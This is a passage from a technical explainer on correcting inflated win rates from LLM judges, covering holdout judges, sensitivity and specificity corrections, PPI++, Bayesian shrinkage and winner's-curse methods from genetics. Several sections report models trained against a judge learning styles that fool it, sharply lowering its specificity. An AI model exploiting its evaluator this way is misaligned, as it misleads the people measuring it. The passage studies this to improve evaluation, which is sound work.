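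Wang also showed a small Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges partly fooled it. This evidence is limited, but it fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that strong judges share more of their errors. A holdout judge may be most useful when the selecting judge is weak.

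A judge's procedure can matter more than which judge is used. In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. This works well when a question has one correct answer, but a judge can't check an essay by comparing it with one it wrote itself.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

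The errors a holdout judge shares with the selecting judge raise its win rate, and its random mistakes lower it. In the running example, the two effects nearly cancel. The holdout judge would prefer the best-of-16 answer to a fresh one 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a perfect reader. To separate the effects, a team needs to know how often the judge is wrong in each direction.

Let $t$ be the true win rate, meaning the share of pairs in which people prefer the trained model's answer. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the chance that it agrees with people when they prefer the trained model's answer, and its specificity $q_0$ is the chance that it agrees when they prefer the starting model's. The judge's win rate $p$ is then

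$$p = t\,q_1 + (1-t)(1-q_0)$$

and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges and estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a sample that people have also labelled.

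Suppose the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, whichever model's response people prefer, and the true win rate is 65%. The win rate measured by the judge is 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59, so a true gain of 15 points over 50% is measured as 9. A judge whose errors are unrelated to selection and favour neither model will always understate a gain.

A judge overstates a gain when it errs more often in the trained model's favour than against it. In the report's opening example, the judge preferred the trained model's answer in 80% of pairs, while people would prefer it in 65%. Even if the judge agreed with people on every pair where they preferred the trained model's answer, it would have to pick the wrong answer in 43% of the pairs where they preferred the starting model's.

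### Why the labels must come from the trained model's outputs

Training a model can change the judge's error rates on its outputs. Suppose the team measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity at 0.8 each before training, and the model then learned a style that the judge overrates, which lowered the specificity to 0.6. If the true win rate is 65%, the judge's uncorrected win rate is 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.66, which is only one point too high, by luck. Correcting it with the old rates gives (0.66 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 = 0.77, which is 12 points too high. Correcting it with the new specificity gives 0.65.

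The experiments on mathematics problems found changes of this kind, many of them larger. Here specificity is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects:

| Judge | Role | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Wang, smaller model) | Selecting | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (Wang, smaller model) | Selecting | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B (Zhou) | Selecting | 0.35 | 0.09 |
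| Llama-3.1-8B (Zhou) | Holdout | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-3-12B (Zhou) | Holdout | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The correction is useless after a change this large. If Zhou had corrected the judge's final acceptance rate of 94% using its original error rates, the estimate would have been about 92%, but only 20% of the answers were correct.

Lee and colleagues' method allows the true rate to differ between the labelled sample and the test data, but it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Training against a judge can directly break that assumption, and the holdout rows in the table show that it can fail for other judges too. Labels for the starting model's outputs therefore can't calibrate a judge for the trained model. Calibration requires labels for a random sample of the trained model's own outputs, paired with the same opponent.

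A judge's error rates can differ between models even when neither model was trained against it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better with Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model separately, and making a weaker claim if they differ much between models.

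The labels also need to be separate from any that the team used to improve the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories of code, but it matched them 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Choosing a judge's instructions by their score on a few labels is also selection, and it inflates the judge's apparent accuracy.

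A team that already has a calibration can test whether it still holds. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes fitting the calibration on one model's outputs, then labelling a small sample from each new model and checking whether the average prediction error is zero. If it isn't, the team should recalibrate or decline to report an absolute value. In a trial on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-5 supplying the labels instead of people, a calibration fitted to one model passed for three others but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. In the example above, 200 labelled pairs would give a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so the test would usually detect the 12-point overstatement.

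### Whether the judge still adds anything

If people have to label the trained model's outputs anyway, the team could report the win rate from those labels. With 500 labelled pairs and a true win rate of 65%, that estimate has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the team instead used the same 500 labels to estimate the judge's error rates and correct its win rate, the standard error would be 4.8 points when $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_0 = 0.6$, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. The correction divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is only 0.4 here, and this magnifies the uncertainty in the error rates.

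Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than the labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate in both directions must be right more than about 85% of the time, and more often if the true win rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met their condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

A method called PPI++ makes better use of a mediocre judge. It starts from the human win rate and adjusts it:

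$$\hat t = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the trained model's win rate according to the human labels, and the two $\hat p$ terms are its win rates according to the judge, on all pairs and on the labelled pairs. If the judge's win rate is lower on the labelled pairs than on all pairs, the labelled sample probably understates the model's win rate, and the formula raises the estimate. The judge's bias cancels because it affects both $\hat p$ terms equally. The method chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the variance, so if the judge's verdicts don't help predict the human labels, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate is close to $\bar y$.

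In the example, $\lambda$ would be about 0.4, and with many unlabelled pairs the judge would make 500 human labels as informative as about 600. The benefit is modest, but it doesn't depend on the judge's error rates staying the same through training. PPI++ also did best in Fiedler's tests. In the biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points rather than 4.8.

### What comparisons alone cannot reveal

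Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to estimate a judge's biases from its own verdicts and subtract them. A common approach adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\Pr(\text{judge prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of an answer, $x$ its length and $c$ the judge's liking for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng et al., 2026) shows that no number of comparisons can determine $c$, because adding $\delta x$ to the quality of every answer and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every probability unchanged, for any $\delta$. For example, if the judge favours one answer by 0.8 points and that answer is 100 words longer, it may be better by 0.8, or better by 0.2 with a length bonus of 0.6. The verdicts would look the same in both cases.

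Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons added no information about $c$. Software still returns a value for $c$ because the fitting procedure includes a prior. Their prior assumes that quality is unrelated to length, so the procedure attributes any part of the score that correlates with length to bias. In their simulations, this correction helped when the true correlation between quality and length was low and did harm when it was high. The crossover was between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the settings. On real data, the correction made the ranking of summaries worse, because people also rated the longer summaries higher.

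Bias toward the first or second position is easier to estimate, since a team can show the judge the same two answers in both orders. Xu and colleagues test for bias toward elaboration in a similar way, by writing the same content in a short and a long version. The two versions are equal in quality by construction, so the judge's preference for the long one measures its bias. However, a model trained against the judge may have learned to exploit other weaknesses that nobody thought to test.

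Their other remedy applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with a few trusted labels at least as well as the raw scores do. With 10 or more labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each sample size. But with 10 labels, it applied the correction in only 34% of the trials where length was misleading.

Adding a second judge doesn't remove the need for labels. If two judges are biased toward length to different degrees, comparing their verdicts can reveal the difference between their biases but not the size of either. A disagreement shows that at least one judge is wrong, but both may overrate the same answers without disagreeing.

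### How to check whether two judges' errors are independent

The correlation between two judges' errors depends on the true label. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) points out that without labels, the same verdicts could come from judges with independent errors or correlated ones. Checking for correlated errors therefore requires human labels, ideally on the trained model's outputs. The check is most useful on pairs where people preferred the starting model's answer, because errors on those pairs inflate the estimated gain.

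Suppose there are 200 such pairs. The selecting judge is wrong on 80 of them (40%) and the holdout judge on 50 (25%). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 20 pairs. If both are in fact wrong on 35, the correlation is

$$\frac{0.175 - 0.40 \times 0.25}{\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.60 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.35$$

With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 0.07, so this would be clear evidence of shared errors. An estimate near zero would rule out a large correlation but could not rule out one of 0.1.

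Some correlation between judges' errors can be harmless. If both judges guess on difficult pairs, they will often be wrong together, but the answer one favours does not predict which the other will favour. To allow for this, Kohli's test groups the items by how much human labellers disagreed about them, then shuffles each judge's errors within each group. This removes any link between the judges except the one due to difficulty. In Kohli's data, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06 after shuffling, so difficulty as measured by human disagreement explained little of the original correlation. Hossain and colleagues, who measured difficulty by how often the open-weight judges erred, also found that adjusting for it barely changed the correlation among leading models.

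If the judges give scores instead of verdicts, the team should subtract each judge's average score for a prompt before comparing the judges. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) reports that a GPT-5 judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores across 5,000 prompts, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Similarly, if both judges overrate every answer to a prompt by the same amount, their errors look correlated, but the gain is unaffected.

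Measuring how often two judges agree on ordinary answers isn't enough to show whether one can safely check the other. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on a fixed test set, scoring 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Only one of them had imitated the gold judge's reasoning, and only the models trained against that judge went on to earn high scores from the gold judge.

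## How to shrink a reported gain with Bayesian methods

Shrinkage corrects a selected score by pulling it toward an average, and the noisier the score, the stronger the pull. Unlike rescoring, it doesn't require new verdicts or labels for every result. Smith and Winkler proposed it as the remedy for the optimizer's curse. It works well if a team knows how noisy its scores are, but when the scores come from a judge, the team often sees only part of the noise.

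### The posterior mean

The method starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how much the options' true values vary before anyone scores them. Suppose the quality of the answers to a prompt is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_q^2$, and each score $s$ equals quality plus an independent normal error with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Bayes' rule weights the prior and the score by their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The result is the posterior mean, the average quality of answers that received that score:

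$$\hat q = m + h\,(s - m), \qquad h = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

The weight $h$ is the reliability. In the running example, $m$ is zero and $h$ is 0.5, so the reported gain of the best of 16 answers shrinks from 2.50 to 1.25, which is its true gain on average.

Smith and Winkler advise calculating the posterior mean of every option, choosing the highest and reporting that number. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains why this leads to no disappointment on average. If $k$ is the chosen option, then

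$$\mathbb{E}[q_k - \hat q_k] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,\mathbb{E}[q_k \mid s] - \hat q_k\,\big] = 0$$

Once the scores are known, the choice and its posterior mean are both fixed. The chosen candidate's true quality is still uncertain, but its average given the scores is, by definition, the posterior mean. This holds for any number of candidates and any rule that chooses by the scores alone. Choosing the candidate with the highest posterior mean also gives at least as much true quality, on average, as any other way of using the same scores.

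This is consistent with the earlier proof that choosing among unbiased estimates leads to disappointment, because "unbiased" has two meanings here. Raw scores are unbiased for a given quality. If the judge scored many answers with a quality of 2, their raw scores would average 2 and their shrunk scores only 1. Shrunk scores are unbiased for a given raw score. Among answers with a raw score of 2, the average quality is 1, which is their shrunk score. Smith and Winkler argue that the second meaning is the relevant one, because a team choosing an answer knows its score but not its quality.

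### Choosing the prior

The guarantee depends on the prior being right. If the team in the running example thought that quality had a variance of 4 instead of 1, it would use a weight of 0.8 and report 2.00. If it assumed a variance of 0.25, it would report 0.50, which is too low. With an extremely wide prior, the posterior means are almost the same as the raw scores. They would still be free of bias if the prior were true, because the options would then differ so much that noise would rarely affect which one came first. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that people's priors are generally too wide, so some overstatement usually remains.

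A team that is unsure of the prior mean can use a hierarchical prior, which gives that mean its own distribution. The scores then shrink toward a weighted average of the team's initial guess at the mean and the candidates' average score. If the guess has a variance of 1 and the scores have a variance of 2, the candidates' average gets 89% of the weight with 16 candidates and 60% with 3.

The prior also has to describe the kind of candidate being evaluated. In pilot runs by Hu and Tang on a question-classification task, a small model's first rewrites of its instructions raised accuracy by 5.6 points on average, while later rewrites lowered it by 9.4. A prior based on first rewrites would make later ones look far too promising.

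Readers of a paper can use the same method. Suppose that, across all the versions that developers of similar methods try, the true gain in win rate averages 3 points with a standard deviation of 4. If a new paper reports a gain of 10 points with a standard error of 5, the posterior mean is 5.7. The reader doesn't need to know how many versions the paper's developers tried. But the prior must include versions that developers dropped, not just published winners, and it must come from trustworthy measurements. If the same kind of judge measured the earlier gains, the prior is inflated too.

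### Estimating the reliability from the scores

Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the scores themselves. For best-of-n, the steps are:

1. Score several answers to each of many prompts, and calculate the variance of the scores around each prompt's average. In the running example this is 2.
2. Estimate how much of that variance is error.
3. Subtract the error variance. The remainder is the estimated variance of true quality. If it is negative, use zero.
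4. Divide the remainder by the total variance to get the reliability.
5. Multiply the winner's lead over its prompt's average by the reliability.

Step 2 is the difficult one. The easiest way to measure error is to have the judge score the same answers twice. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the per-call variance, which is 0.5 here. Subtracting that from the total score variance of 2 leaves 1.5, so the reliability appears to be 0.75 and the gain shrinks to 1.87, which is still 50% above the true gain of 1.25. The corrected gain is too high because the remaining 1.5 includes 0.5 from persistent judge error as well as 1.0 from quality, and repeat calls can't separate the two.

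The main limit on using Smith and Winkler's remedy with judges is that the calculation counts a judge's persistent error as quality. In an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to different versions of a product, the error comes from who happened to be in each group, and differences among customers show how large it is. A typical reward model, by contrast, has no per-call noise, so the calculation leaves the gain at 2.50. The more consistent a judge is, the less this method corrects its scores, even if the judge is consistently wrong.

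Scores from another source can reveal more of the error. The team has the other source score the same answers, calculates the covariance between the two sets of scores within each prompt, and divides it by the variance of the selecting judge's scores. With the holdout judge from the previous section, whose persistent errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the selecting judge's, the results are:

| Source of the second scores | Estimated reliability | Shrunk gain |
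|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Same judge, called again | 0.75 | 1.87 |
| Holdout judge | 0.65 | 1.62 |
| People | 0.50 | 1.25 |

These are the same gains that each source would report if it rescored the winners, because shrinkage predicts the result of that rescoring. The advantage of shrinkage is that a team can estimate the judge's reliability once, on ordinary answers, and apply it to many later choices. But this assumes that the judge is just as reliable on the winners, which can be badly wrong after training against that judge, as the changes in specificity in the previous section show.

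Human ratings can be imprecise because raters' random errors don't change the covariance on average, although they make the estimate less certain. If those errors are as large as the judge's total error, the standard error of the reliability is about 0.06 with 200 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair come from the same prompt. The shrunk gain would then be 1.25, plus or minus 0.15.

Estimates from a handful of candidates are much less stable. Suppose a team has only five checkpoints, and real differences and known noise each contribute a variance of 1 to their scores. About 26% of the time, the scores will vary less than the noise alone would predict. The team would then estimate a reliability of zero and conclude that the checkpoints are all equally good. (The formula also assumes normally distributed quality. When that assumption fails, the right amount of shrinkage varies with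 the score, and Tweedie's formula can estimate it.)

### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all the candidates have the same prior and equally noisy scores, the team chooses the same answer as before and reports a smaller gain.

Unequal noise can change the choice. The comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* include the example of ten boxes of coins, one correctly labelled 50 and nine holding 45 coins each under unreliable labels. Another commenter asked how to apply the correction mathematically. Empirical Bayes provides a way:

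- The nine unreliable labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5.
- Each label's error is the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, which has a variance of 66.5.
- That leaves a variance of 5.0 for real differences between the boxes, so the reliability is 0.07.
- The highest label, 60, shrinks to 49.4.

The label on the box marked 50 has no error, so shrinkage leaves it at 50 and picks the right box. Shrinkage still overestimates the other box by about four coins.

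Ben-Haim questions where the distributions for a Bayesian analysis would come from, and offers a method that needs only the size of each option's possible error. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value, then picks the option that can tolerate the largest overestimate, relative to its typical error, and still reach that minimum. Suppose one box of coins is labelled 50 and another is labelled 60, but the second label is less reliable. Someone who needs 45 coins should take the first box, which is certain to have enough, while someone who needs 55 should take the second, because the first can't have enough. The method helps with the choice but doesn't provide a corrected gain to report.

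Candidates can also have different priors. Suppose a team draws answers from two models, and the stronger model's answers are one point better on average. If the scores for both have a reliability of 0.5, the team should choose an answer from the weaker model only if it scores more than one point higher than the stronger model's answer. Choosing by raw scores would pick too many answers from the weaker model that scored well by luck.

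The prior matters for keep-if-better rules too. If most changes are harmful, a small measured improvement is more likely to be luck than progress. With independent errors, Hu and Tang show that the best rule for a single decision is to accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds

$$-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect of a proposed change, $s^2$ is the variance of those effects and $e^2$ is the variance of the measurement error. For the later rewrites in their pilot, $\mu$ was −9.4 points and $s$ was 7.1. If the error variance is 0.1 per test question, which is within the range they report, a rewrite should have to gain about 12 points on a 16-question test but only 0.7 points on a 256-question test. Thresholds like this improved isolated decisions in their experiments but not complete runs.

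### Errors that all candidates share

Shrinking the estimated gains toward the group's average corrects the winner's lead over the other candidates, but not an error in the average itself. For example, if the starting model happened to score badly, all the gains will still look too large.

Hu and Tang derive a formula that allows for this. Let $\hat\Delta_k$ be the measured gain of candidate $k$, $\bar\Delta$ the average measured gain of all $K$ candidates, and $\mu$ the prior mean. If $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the measured gains within the group, $h_w$ the share of that variance that is real, and $e_c^2$ the variance of the shared error, the posterior mean is

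$$\mu + h_w(\hat\Delta_k - \bar\Delta) + \frac{h_w\,\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2 + K e_c^2}\,(\bar\Delta - \mu)$$

Suppose four checkpoints have judged gains of 0, 0, 1 and 3 points, with an average of 1 and a variance of 2. If half of the variance reflects real differences between the checkpoints, shrinking toward the average reduces the winner's gain from 3 to 2. If the checkpoints also share an error with a variance of 1, and the prior mean is zero, the full formula reduces the winner's gain to 1.17. In that case, most of the average gain is probably shared error.

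The prior mean has to come from outside the group, for instance from a pilot with held-out scores, because you can't tell from the checkpoints' own scores whether their average gain of 1 is real or comes from an error they share. Shared error is often large. In Hu and Tang's runs, where four rewrites at a time competed with the same current version, it accounted for roughly 40% to 56% of the error variance in a measured gain.

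The formula also assumes that the shared error is zero on average. If every checkpoint has learned to write long answers and the judge overrates length, the shared error is always positive. The team then has to measure it, either with human labels or with a holdout judge that doesn't have the same bias.

### How well shrinkage works in practice

Hu and Tang tested shrinkage within single rounds of selection, in runs where Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. Every rewrite was also scored on 600 held-out questions. Hu and Tang estimated the noise from how much the difference between two rewrites' scores varied from question to question. They then subtracted it from the spread of the rewrites' scores, using only data available up to that round.

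With 16 test questions, the winners' measured lead over the other rewrites in their round was 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinkage brought the average lead within 0.6 points of the held-out result. However, reliability estimates from single runs varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, and were too high where the rewrites barely differed.

This result is good evidence that shrinkage works when the team can measure all the noise. The tasks had known answers, so nearly all the error came from having only a few questions. The test didn't include a judge biased toward long or flattering answers, so it doesn't show that shrinkage can remove persistent judge error.

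Hu and Tang also used a prior from a separate pilot to predict how much rewrites accepted in the first round would overstate their gains. With 16 questions, they predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points and observed 9.1. Predictions for individual settings were often several points off. In one setting, they predicted 7.0 points and observed 12.9. Over whole runs, shrinkage without such a prior removed most of the average overstatement, but it left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings because all the candidates shared those errors.

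Other corrections sometimes do better. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, simulated experiments that compare two or more treatments and report the result for the best one. They compared shrinkage with several alternatives, including cross-fitting, which chooses a winner on half the data, measures it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. No method was best throughout:

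- With two treatments that differed by at most half a standard deviation, cross-fitting had the least bias.
- When the difference was 0.8 standard deviations or more, the winner's uncorrected average did best, because the better treatment nearly always won.
- In simulations matched to a commercial A/B testing platform, where 82% of treatments had no effect, shrinkage had the lowest squared error with few treatments. Corrections based on resampling overtook it as the number rose toward ten.

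Cross-fitting reduces bias but leads to worse choices, because each choice uses only half the data. A formula in the same paper gives the chance of picking the worse of two treatments that are half a standard deviation apart. With 100 participants, it is 0.6% using all the data and 3.9% using half. Shrinkage uses all the data to choose. When a judge is used, cross-fitting also leaves the judge's persistent errors in place.

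Berman and colleagues warn that shrinkage can over-correct when one option is far better than the rest, because it treats part of the real lead as luck. When two treatments have measured averages four standard errors apart, their version of shrinkage lowers the winner's result by a quarter of a standard error. If the true gap is also four standard errors, selection inflates the result by only about 0.01 standard errors. A team could over-correct in this way if one checkpoint fixed a serious fault that all the others still had. Berman and colleagues also caution that with few options, the estimate of how much the options truly differ is noisy.

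### Shrinkage that only helps with training

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses the same mathematics for a different purpose, to estimate how each person uses a rating scale. Two people may agree about which answers are better but use a 0–100 scale differently, with one giving higher scores overall or spreading them more widely. PEBS fits a straight line for each person that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating. It then shrinks the line's slope and offset toward the population average, with more shrinkage for people who have rated few answers.

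Raj tested this with 1,394 raters from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. Shrinkage reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings by 8.6% compared with using one line for everybody, while separate lines without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0%. Shrinkage was more accurate than the common line once a person had given five ratings but less accurate at around three. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings to match the common line. Shrinkage reduced the prediction error for 72% of raters and increased it for 28%. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority groups, because shrinkage pulls predictions for people with unusual views and few ratings toward the majority.

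PEBS doesn't correct a gain for selection. Raj proves that if each person's line slopes upward, the conversion never changes which answer scores highest, so best-of-n picks the same winner. PEBS also doesn't estimate how much of that winner's score was luck. Most of its improvement came from the offsets, which cancel when you subtract a person's score for the starting model from the same person's score for the trained model.

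Shrinking rewards can still matter in training, because reinforcement learning responds to the size of rewards as well as their order. In one experiment, training collapsed at a KL divergence of 1.0 or more with the uncorrected reward, but not with the shrunk one. Raj also describes EBPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a group of answers to each prompt, rewards each answer relative to a baseline, and shrinks those baselines to make training more stable. Either method could produce a better model, but that model's judged gain would need the same correction as any other.

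## Which corrections from genetics carry over

Geneticists have had to correct selected estimates on a much larger scale than machine learning teams have. A genome-wide association study tests up to several million genetic variants (places where people's DNA commonly differs) for links to a disease or a trait such as height. Researchers then report only the variants that pass a strict threshold, usually a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. A variant is more likely to pass if chance exaggerated its effect, a bias geneticists call the winner's curse, so reported effects tend to shrink when another study measures them.

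In an example from Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, researchers picked ten variants from a scan for type 1 diabetes and retested them in about 9,000 other people. All ten estimated effects were smaller in the retest, averaging 45% of their original size on a log scale. The estimated increase in the odds of disease fell from 37% to 16% for the top variant and from 33% to zero for another.

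The bias comes partly from the threshold and partly from ranking. Even without a threshold, chance has probably inflated the estimated effect of the top-ranked variant. Some corrections deal only with the threshold, so a team that uses them when picking the best of many checkpoints would still have the bias from ranking.

### Conditional likelihood

Zöllner and Pritchard published an early correction for the threshold in 2007. Ghosh, Zou and Wright simplified it in *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans* (2008) so that it needs only an estimate and its standard error. The correction estimates the true effect by finding the value that best explains a result, given that researchers report only results that pass the threshold.

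Let $z$ be the measured effect divided by its standard error, $\mu$ the true effect in the same units and $c$ the threshold. If researchers report only results above $c$, the likelihood is

$$L(\mu) = \frac{\varphi(z-\mu)}{\Phi(\mu-c)}$$

The numerator is the ordinary likelihood, and the denominator is the chance that a result with true effect $\mu$ passes the threshold. The likelihood is highest where

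$$z = \mu + \frac{\varphi(\mu-c)}{\Phi(\mu-c)}$$

The right-hand side is the average z-score of the results that pass. *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* (So, Yip and Sham, 2010) points out that the corrected estimate is therefore the true effect for which the average z-score of passing results would equal the z-score the study found.

Suppose a team will ship a new model only if it beats the old one significantly more than half the time. The team compares 625 pairs of answers and measures a win rate of 55%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The z-score is 2.5, which passes the threshold of 1.96. If the true effect were 1.0 standard error, results that pass would overestimate it by 1.49 standard errors on average, for a mean z-score of 2.49. The measured z-score of 2.5 therefore corrects to about 1.0, which is a win rate of about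 52%.

| Measured win rate | z-score | Corrected z-score | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.2% | 2.1 | −4.9 | 40% |
| 54.6% | 2.3 | −0.4 | 49% |
| 55% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 52% |
| 56% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 55% |
| 58% | 4.0 | 3.9 | 58% |

The first row is absurd. When a result only just passes, the formula estimates that the new model is much worse than the old one, because only very bad models would have passing results that cluster so close to the threshold. Genetic studies avoid this problem because their thresholds are two-sided, so they also report variants that lower the risk of disease. With a two-sided threshold, the correction never turns a positive result negative. If the threshold is 1.96, for example, a z-score of 2.1 corrects to 0.6 and one of 2.5 corrects to 1.1.

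The corrected figure of 1.0 is also very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval that allows for the threshold runs from −4.5 to 4.3, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 for the usual interval. Other estimators, described by So and colleagues, use the same likelihood. Choosing the effect for which 2.5 would be the median passing result gives 1.5, and averaging over the whole likelihood gives −0.4. That average is a Bayesian estimate with a flat prior, which treats a disastrous model as no less likely than a slightly worse one. A team that knows roughly how much its changes usually help would do better to use that knowledge as a prior.

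Zhong and Prentice (2008), in *Bias-reduced estimators and confidence intervals for odds ratios in genome-wide association studies*, also propose weighted averages of the corrected and uncorrected estimates. In their simulations, these methods reduced the bias, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even when a study had little chance of detecting the effect.

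None of these estimators corrects for the bias from picking the top-ranked result. They barely change a result far above the threshold, because it would have passed anyway. In the data that Bowden and Dudbridge analyze, the method from *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans* left the top diabetes variant at an odds ratio of 1.37 and the top Crohn's disease variant at 1.55. In the retests, both had an odds ratio of 1.16. For a checkpoint with a z-score of 4.0, the correction lowers the score only to 3.9, but if the checkpoint was the best of four equally good ones with independent errors, its score is too high by 1.03 on average.

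### Corrections that use all the results

Correcting for ranking requires the other candidates' results. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) popularized a way to do this that Robbins had first reported in 1956. If $p(z)$ is the density of all the z-scores, the average true effect of candidates with a score of $z$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid z] = z + \frac{d}{dz}\log p(z)$$

To derive it, write $p(z)$ as the average of $\varphi(z-\mu)$ over all true effects. Its derivative is the average of $(\mu-z)\,\varphi(z-\mu)$, and dividing by $p(z)$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid z] - z$. The true effects can have any distribution. If they are normal, the result matches the Gaussian shrinkage in the previous section.

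For example, suppose that in a large set of experiments, 40 candidates have z-scores between 2.0 and 2.5, and 20 have z-scores between 2.5 and 3.0. The logarithm of the count falls by 0.69 over a distance of 0.5, which is a slope of −1.39. The formula adds this slope to the score, so 2.5 is corrected to 1.1. The correction is downward because lower scores are more common, so a candidate that scores 2.5 is more likely to be a weaker one that got lucky than a stronger one that got unlucky.

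The formula needs a lot of data because it depends on a slope. With 4 and 2 candidates in the two ranges instead of 40 and 20, the correction would be the same, but moving one candidate from the lower range to the upper would eliminate it. Statisticians fit a smooth curve to all the counts, which helps in the middle of the distribution but less at the extremes, where the winners are.

Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, simulated 1,500 noisy measurements of true values that fell into two clusters. Tweedie's formula reduced the average squared error from 1 to 0.58, compared with the 0.56 possible if the exact distribution of true values were known. Efron estimates that a related method would still reach about 0.64 with 150 measurements.

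Efron also discusses which cases should be pooled. Pooling traffic accidents with flood claims might improve an insurer's estimates on average, but few people would want flood claims to influence the estimate for a particular accident. Similarly, if a team pools small changes in learning rate with completely new training methods and a new method wins, the small changes could pull its estimate down too far.

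Bigdeli, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *A simple yet accurate correction for winner's curse*, propose a shortcut called the FDR inverse quantile transformation. They start from a standard adjustment for testing many hypotheses, which controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. The adjustment multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank, with the smallest p-value ranked first. If a lower-ranked result ends up with a smaller value, the higher-ranked one takes that value too. Bigdeli and colleagues then convert the adjusted p-value $p^*$ back to a z-score:

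$$\hat z = \text{sign}(z)\;\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{p^*}{2}\right)$$

If the best of 20 candidates has a z-score of 3.0, its p-value is 0.0027. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.054, which corresponds to a corrected z-score of 1.9. If ten of the 20 candidates had z-scores of 3.0, the adjusted p-value would be 0.0054 and each corrected z-score would be 2.8. This method makes smaller corrections when more candidates have strong results.

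Bigdeli and colleagues used the corrected scores from one schizophrenia study to predict which genomic regions would be significant in another with about four times as many participants. They predicted 46 regions, and the larger study confirmed 34 of them. The smaller study had found only 11 significant regions. But the larger study included the earlier participants, and 18 of the 34 regions lie in one stretch of chromosome 6, so the result is weaker evidence than 34 independent confirmations would be.

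The method has a more serious problem for preference optimization because it pulls scores toward zero. That makes sense for genetic variants, most of which have little or no effect on a given disease. But suppose 20 checkpoints are each truly better than the starting model by five standard errors, with independent measurement errors. The highest score will be about 6.9. The transformation lowers this to 6.4, which removes less than a quarter of the overstatement. The adjustment is small because every checkpoint is clearly better than the starting model, even though the winner's lead over the others is entirely luck.

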